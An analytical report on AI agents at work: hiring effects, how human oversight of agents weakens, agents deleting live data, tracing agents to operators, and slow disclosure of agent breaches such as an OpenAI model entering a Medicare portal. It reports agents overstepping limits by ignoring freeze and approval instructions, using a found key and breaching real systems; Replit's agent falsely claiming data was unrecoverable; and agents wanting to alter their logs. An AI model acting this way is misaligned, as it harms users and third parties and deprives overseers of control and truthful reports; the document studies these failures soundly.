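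Agents can't explain most of the gap. By the same measure, it was already 15% in July 2025, before OpenClaw existed and when the best agents were failing nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. Employers could have hired fewer juniors because chatbots helped experienced staff get more done, but that wouldn't mean agents had taken over the work.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. A new employee at home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so an experienced one becomes the safer choice. Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more suitable for remote work. The paper's rankings of occupations on these two measures had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A study that looks only at AI could therefore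 easily attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

One study used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia for 2017 to 2025 to compare how hiring changed in occupations more and less exposed to AI and to remote work. Considered separately, each kind of exposure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in occupations with well above average exposure, relative to those well below average. When both were included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

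For remote work, the researchers could also check what employers had actually done. From 2023 to 2025, juniors made up a smaller share of hires at firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 than at other firms with a similar mix of occupations. The researchers did not run an equivalent test on firms that had adopted AI. A rough measure of AI exposure could make AI's effect look too small, but in their simulations the measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce these results.

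The timing also fits remote work better than AI. The economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Employ America notes that only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI as late as September 2023. But the early start can't explain why the gap in the ADP data kept widening until mid-2026, long after the shift to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that jobs exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic and were back to their earlier relative level by November 2022, so a simple return to normal should have ended then.

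Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could with the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They attribute the disagreement to the data. ADP's records come from payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler's come from online profiles, and "junior" means young in one study and low-ranking in the other.

### How the findings fit together

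The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler's main result is about the share of new hires who are junior. If a firm hires 50 juniors and 50 seniors one year and 50 juniors and 75 seniors the next, that share drops from 50% to 40% even though junior hiring hasn't changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the young people on the payroll, and their data run into 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's stop in 2025.

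Remote work and AI may also both be responsible. Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, written-down tasks, the form AI can most easily handle. New York Fed economists quoted in Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) partly blame remote work for young graduates' difficulties so far but think AI may matter more from now on.

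Unemployment figures are less alarming than the 19% gap because they don't count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a warehouse job. Wu's finding (September 2026) of no spike in graduate unemployment is therefore compatible with a real decline in hiring for exposed jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young workers both with and without degrees, and treats this as evidence that AI is probably not the cause, since graduates are more exposed to it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same divergence in occupations where few workers have degrees, which weakens this inference because AI could be affecting both groups. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt both.

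### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Even if all the attributions were correct, the cuts would amount to less than 0.1% of US jobs. The figures rely on employers' stated reasons for the cuts, and by "AI" employers may not mean agents.

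Employers have reasons to cite AI for staffing decisions whether or not it is the cause. Investors are likely to prefer a company that is automating to one that lacks customers, and Fortune (2026) suggests that AI may be a convenient justification for hiring decisions. Fortune also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who says there is "zero evidence" of job losses because of AI. He relies on steady employment figures, but total employment can hold steady while one group loses jobs, as in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that layoffs have been more common among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

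To test an employer's claim, outsiders would need to know how much of the work, if any, the agent was doing before the cuts, and whether the work then went to contractors, an office abroad or remaining staff working overtime. Commonwealth Bank's explanation failed on these points. Checking again a year later would be worthwhile because a company may start recruiting, as Klarna did. Comparing the company with similar ones that didn't adopt agents would also help, though early adopters may already have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

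Some employers may also cut staff because they expect agents to do the work next year. AI would have caused those layoffs, but no agent would have replaced anybody yet, and the employers might have to hire again if the agents weren't good enough.

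## Does human oversight of working agents hold up?

A person still checks most working agents to some degree. The checks tend to weaken as agents do more, because people approve requests out of habit and can't read everything agents produce. In several cases, an agent deleted live data while its operator believed it would ask first.

### How much supervision agents get

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. In agents that customers had built on Claude, it could see only separate tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message), and it sampled 998,481 of them.

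A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that figure had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Long unattended runs were therefore rare, though turn length doesn't show whether anybody was watching.

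Claude Code's default at the time was to ask the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which would be a shift from human in the loop to human on the loop. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching for harm. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of the time they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

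Among the tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude judged this from the text around each call, so it couldn't see any later check in the customer's own systems. Even if irreversible actions are rare, they can affect a large share of jobs. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent taking 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one that was. In practice such actions must cluster in certain kinds of work, so many agents never take them while a few take them often. People were less involved in harder work, with some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

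*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. The survey covered 86 systems in use or on trial, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, which had often deliberately limited their agents' autonomy and released them first to their own staff, where mistakes would do less harm. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. The study also ended in November 2025, the month OpenClaw first appeared.

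Agents need more human help on longer tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figure excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It shows that people were still steering the agents, but not whether they caught the mistakes that mattered. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent work per eight-hour day. A researcher with an average share couldn't follow all of it even if she did nothing else.

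### Approval by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command was harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect.

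Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous prompt. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own data may well do better. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. The rate may also have fallen because the testers who got through 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest.

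Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the approval prompts. In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In this test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so 110 would have got past both.

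Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because customers get more out of agents that run for hours without stopping. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its data suggest that this review would be more useful if people checked plans rather than individual commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but people do seem to read plans. Many had stopped reading commands altogether, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

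### More code than people can read

Engineers who review their colleagues' code have a different problem with volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

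The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the same months as the totals, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled. AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers had less time for all code, not just AI's.

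The company's usual signs of trouble didn't get worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If thinner review had let in a lot of code that broke things immediately, developers would have had to revert more of it. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. Code that exposes customer records to strangers won't be reverted until someone finds the problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. Developers may never revert code that makes a program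 slightly harder to maintain. The merge rate is even less informative, because a reviewer who approves everything keeps it high however bad the code is.

Flat rates could also have a more reassuring explanation. Automated reviewers may catch as much as people did, or people may never have caught much. The company could find out by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of the changes that nobody commented on, and by tracing each fault that reached customers back to the review of the change that caused it.

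Human review is also thinning in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people probably account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had the agents, to below 30%. Their work was already getting less review than most at the start of that period.

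*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was the reverse for code that people wrote without AI. Projects have good reason to check outsiders more carefully, because outsiders are less likely to know what else a change might break.

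### Checking the agent's own account

A reviewer with too much to read may rely on the agent's description of its work. Sumner relied on such descriptions when agents translated Bun, though he also had a million automated checks. Without such checks, a reviewer can miss an error because the agent's report is false, as some reports were from the agents in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory.

An AI tool that can't change anything itself can still mislead the person using it. Amazon said in March 2026 that one of several recent incidents on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A human was in the loop in the sense that the engineer took the action, but the engineer had no better information than the tool did. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames its own systems for letting one team's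 error spread so far.

### Four failures with real access

In four widely reported incidents, agents deleted things that people were using:

| Incident | What the agent could do | What people relied on | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change a live database | A freeze on changes and an order to show them first | Data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies | The customer restored the data himself |
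| Amazon, December 2025 | Change a live system with an operator's permissions | The agent's default of asking first | A reported 13-hour interruption to one service | Amazon added mandatory peer review |
| Meta researcher, February 2026 | Delete email from a real inbox | An instruction to suggest deletions and wait | More than 200 emails | The owner stopped the agent at her computer |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Delete stored data with a login key kept for another purpose | Written rules, presumed limits on the key, and backups | The live database and its backups | An old backup at first, then the missing data within days |

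According to Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language requests, when it deleted his database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The agent had disregarded an order to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but he tried anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, and promised a planning-only mode.

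PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened there on 24 April. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, with a login key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same place, so both were gone in nine seconds. The damage reached people who had never heard of the agent.

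The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 30 April, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway both said the data was back.

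Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The confession suggests that the model had access to the rules, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote it afterwards, when asked to explain itself, and a language model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is true. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Railway's design did make the accident worse, but PocketOS had also left a powerful key where the agent could find it and had not kept its own recent backup elsewhere.

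Amazon disputes that its coding agent Kiro caused a service outage. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder also reports that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody else had to approve the changes. Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says that only a cost-tracking tool failed, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the outage. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action. Amazon also denies that there was a second outage, which employees had described to the Financial Times.

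The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because an agent could have deleted something using access that faulty controls gave it. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which also suggests that there had been too little human oversight.

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told her OpenClaw agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the agent failed to wait for approval during compaction, in which the software shortens earlier text because the model can't read it all at once. According to Dataconomy, compaction removed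 her safety instruction. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with the agent by instant message to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. More testing on the small inbox probably wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it seems to have occurred only with a large one.

### What the cases have in common

In each case, the software allowed the agent to act, but little or nothing enforced the restriction on it. Replit's agent and the one at PocketOS acted against instructions that were only soft constraints, and Yue's agent lost the instructions she had given it. At Amazon, the engineers could let the agent proceed without a second person's approval. The agents also had more access than they needed. Yue's agent could have listed suggestions without permission to delete anything, and the agent at PocketOS did not need access to live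 data for a job in a test environment.

Watching the agents wouldn't have helped much either. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, and Yue was watching her agent while it deleted her mail. A person supervising an agent needs a stop button that works from anywhere and a way to undo what the agent does before they press it.

Part of this pattern comes from which cases become public. An agent can delete a live database only if nothing blocks it, so every successful deletion involves a missing block, even if agents hardly ever disregard instructions. Deletions that a block prevented mostly go unreported. Anthropic describes one from its own offices, in which auto mode stopped Claude after it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 running units of software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

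### Would a person have made the same mistake?

Amazon says the same misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or a manual action. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the error but points out that in this case an agent did. Amazon's objection is still a good one, because people delete the wrong database too, and many protections against accidental deletion are older than AI agents. If a company gives an employee a key that can destroy everything, and keeps its only recent backups in the same place as the data, it is taking a serious risk whether or not it uses agents.

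There are some reasons to expect agents to do worse than human employees with the same access. An employee with a login problem would probably ask a colleague before searching unrelated files for another key. An employee who had read "don't delete anything yet" wouldn't forget it because the inbox was large. Agents might also do better, because they don't get tired and can check the documentation before every command, though the agent at PocketOS didn't check it. Anecdotes aren't enough to show which effect is larger.

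A fair comparison would need the number of destructive mistakes made by agents and by people, including those a safeguard caught, and the number of changes each group made to live systems. Both groups would need the same permissions, similar tasks and the same amount of review. Companies would also have to record both groups' mistakes equally carefully, because an engineer who restores a deleted file before anybody notices may never mention it, while an agent's deletion will appear in its log. The comparison would also have to account for severity, since losing one database is worse than losing a hundred scratch files.

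If people made a destructive mistake in 1 of every 10,000 changes and agents made one in 2 of every 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company that He and colleagues studied produced 196,212 pull requests in 28 months. A single company of that size couldn't answer the question, but a large cloud provider probably could. Amazon says that it reviews its operational incidents regardless of their effect on customers, so it may already have counted many of the mistakes.

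The closest published comparison is between two ways of supervising agents and doesn't include people working alone. Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where a person approved the actions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

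Agents could make fewer mistakes per change than people and still cause more accidents. If they made half as many mistakes per change but three times as many changes, a company that switched to agents would have 50% more accidents, and fewer employees who knew the systems well enough to repair the damage.

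## Can an agent's action be traced to the person behind it?

When agents deleted data at Replit and PocketOS, the first people to complain already knew whose agent had done it. A stranger harmed by an agent starts with much less and has to establish five things:

1. An agent did it, not a person.
2. Which agent it was.
3. Who operated it.
4. What the operator had told it to do.
5. Who could have stopped it.

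Public records can often show that an agent was involved and which account it used, but the operator's name and instructions are usually in private records, if anyone kept them.

### Where the MJ Rathbun case stalled

Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked in an article, got further in tracing it than most people would. He could show fairly well from its website and round-the-clock activity that an agent was involved. It was harder to say which agent, because the name on the GitHub account didn't identify the model behind it. According to the Longterm Wiki's copy of one of Shambaugh's posts, the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* identifies neither the operator nor the model.

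GitHub's public records identified the agent's account but not its operator, and in one comment the agent named its own account as its deployer. Shambaugh appealed for the operator to come forward. He asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and then post that key from one of the agent's accounts. This would expose impostors, since only someone who controlled an account could post from it, but it wouldn't reveal the operator's name. The operator eventually came forward anonymously.

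Shambaugh knew the agent's instructions only from what the operator chose to publish. He had asked for the history of SOUL.md, because a single copy doesn't show who added a line or when, but the operator couldn't fully reconstruct it. Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, since a tool for untraceable harassment is as worrying as software that attacks people unprompted. That is a fair point about the danger, but the answer still affects how much blame the operator deserves.

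The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, but didn't explain why it kept running after the article appeared. The model providers could presumably have stopped it too, but each saw only part of its work, and outsiders didn't know which provider to ask.

### What each remedy would settle

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI and tracing its owners, and for platforms to enforce them. Researchers had already proposed several ways to do this.

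*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests marking some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, with identifiers that certain parties can see. The simplest identifier shows only that an agent was involved. A unique identifier could link the action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that provides it as a service).

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) describes an ID that would belong to one instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, just as an ID can belong to a particular Boeing 747 rather than to the model. This matters for tracing because thousands of people may be using the same product when one instance causes harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help people respond to an incident. An operating system numbers its running programs so that an administrator can stop a faulty one without stopping the others,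 and IDs could make the same possible for agents.

An outsider also needs a way to look up an agent's identifier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which anybody on the internet can refer to. If a shop receives a strange order from an agent with a global identifier, the shop could query the agent's home organisation, which would match the identifier to its records and confirm that the agent exists.

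Confirming that an agent exists doesn't reveal who runs it. *AICID* (2026), a prototype register for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, would list each agent's human operator, base model and version. A journal could ask for the agent's identifier when it receives a paper and check it against the register. How useful the link to an operator is depends on how carefully someone has verified the operator's identity. On Moltbook, most of the X accounts linked to agents had neither a picture nor a description, so a person harmed by an agent would often follow the link and find another pseudonym.

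Activity logs could show what the operator told the agent. OpenClaw already saves a transcript of each run, but on the operator's computer, where the operator can delete it. A log held by the model developer would be harder to tamper with, though when an agent uses models from several developers, as MJ Rathbun did, each developer would have only part of the log. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either, since some agents in OpenAI's July test showed an interest in altering theirs.

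A website can recognise an agent by marks on its traffic. The simplest is a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the program, but any program can send a false one. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request using a secret key, and websites can check the signature against a matching key that OpenAI publishes. Only the secret key can produce a signature that passes this check, so a website can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. The website doesn't learn which customer was behind the request, but OpenAI could presumably find out.

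OpenAI can sign these requests because ChatGPT Agent runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. MJ Rathbun ran on a machine its operator controlled. The model providers only supplied the text that told the software what to do, so they could not sign what the agent sent to GitHub.

### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025:

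| What they found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A published safety evaluation of the agent, not just its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is AI | 21 |
| A stable name and range of internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Traffic made to look like an ordinary Chrome browser's | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

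The four agents with their own safety evaluations are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Testing the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

These figures cover what developers documented, not how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may well tell people they are AI. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments. Developers may have published more since then. OpenClaw isn't among the seven open-source products in the index, so the figures don't cover the software that most Moltbook agents use.

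Websites can block agents that identify themselves, which gives developers a reason not to mark them. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet browser, complaining that it didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and needn't follow rules that websites wrote for automated crawlers. The argument has some merit, since the user could have opened the page herself. But if a site can't tell agents from people, it can't limit automated traffic or find out whose agent did some damage.

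### Objections to identifying agents

If a person's agent showed the same ID at every shop, it would be easy to compile a record of everything she bought. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. A stolen ID could make an innocent owner look responsible for someone else's actions, as Moltbook's exposed login keys could have done.

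A register could reduce the loss of privacy by showing websites only a number and releasing the owner's name only after someone had demonstrated harm. The injured person would then depend on whoever kept the register to release the name. Chan thinks IDs are most warranted where an agent could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting real people. A scheme limited to those uses would exempt a lot of private activity but still cover an agent that emails strangers.

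Anonymous speech is harder to accommodate. If MJ Rathbun's operator had typed the article himself, he would not have had to give his name to a register of agents. A rule for agents' posts would have to distinguish text an agent published on its own from text a person wrote with an agent's help. Researchers studying Moltbook couldn't reliably tell the two apart. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as employees reporting misconduct, might use an agent to write or publish for them.

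People who run agents at home can ignore the scheme by downloading a model, connecting it to open-source software and attaching no identifier. Platforms could turn away unidentified agents, but an operator could tell the agent to pose as a person. To prevent that, a platform would have to make its human users prove their identity too, which would intrude on their privacy much more than the agent register would. Identifiers are therefore most promising for agents that companies host and for operators who want others to trust them, and would have helped much less against MJ Rathbun's operator.

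### The Medicare portal

A large company is easy to identify once somebody knows that its agent caused the harm, but the people affected may not know that anything happened. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model was researching government spending per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria.

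IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed medical records. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a review of earlier training and testing, and by 12 August it had recorded the breach internally. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents released on 23 November to trace what happened next. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the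 portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and he announced it on 24 September.

The agency therefore received notice 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

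The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The government also understated what the agents had accessed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the agents' activity on three other government sites "entirely normal" and said they had accessed only public information. OpenAI's statement said the agents had also obtained internal configuration data from two of those sites, and that it was unclear whether some of the Victorian health department's material was meant to be accessible.

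On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to give partial information early. The mistake about credentials supports his point, since the notice was still inaccurate after four weeks of waiting.

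Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the model had done more than OpenAI reported, but only after OpenAI told it about the breach. In both this case and MJ Rathbun's, outsiders know about the instructions mainly from the operator.

OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents took unintended actions. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review went back to November 2025. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Outsiders can't easily check either company's search.

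### How other incidents became public

The delay before publication varied a great deal:

| Incident | When it happened | What the developer knew or did first | When its role became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Tests from April | Learned of the breaches by 30 July | 30 July, through Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Dates unclear | By late September |
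| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Under way by June | Staff apparently visited the wiki, and the posts then stopped | 4 September, through outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | Recorded it by 12 August and told the agency on 10 September | 24 September, through the government |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July | Made the connection and told Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July, through OpenAI |

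Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates of the Anthropic cases. The Gemini case also occurred during a cybersecurity test. bzh.life reports that it is considered the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, but one of the Anthropic cases may have happened earlier.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, whereas Services Australia waited at least four weeks to be told. Hugging Face was already dealing with a break-in, while nobody in Australia had noticed anything. Two cases are too few to show that companies move faster when the victim already knows, but they do have less to gain from silence in that situation.

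In the wiki case, outsiders traced the agents before the company confirmed the incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. Fortune (2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident a day after the researchers published and acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed it. Most websites don't keep a public history of every change, so outsiders could rarely repeat such an investigation.

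### Duties to report

OpenAI has signed a European Union code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit either category. The Medicare breach is closer to the first, though that may depend on whether the code covers other organisations' systems or only the developer's own. A report to European officials wouldn't necessarily have reached an agency in Australia.

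OpenAI has since set its own deadlines for publishing incidents. According to news reports cited in an Australian official's email of 18 September, these are six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. A 12-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before the email to Services Australia. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, which weakens the commitment. It has also promised clearer procedures for notifying people about incidents in tests that outside organisations run on its models.

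Australia is considering a legal duty to report AI safety incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach, but it didn't publish the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That wording would cover both the breach and the wiki. Another is to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses promptly. This could encourage early reports, though it might shield a company that should have prevented the incident.

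None of this is in force yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government quickly. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting, but neither has yet had to accept a specific deadline or penalty.

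A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had reported within three days of 12 August, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier but still 57 days after the breach. To shorten the rest, companies would have to monitor agents while they work instead of searching old records months later. The government also needs somewhere to receive urgent reports, since this one took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

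The public may not find out about a breach even if the victim is notified. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to secure the system, but an embarrassed agency has the same reason to keep a breach quiet as the company that caused it.

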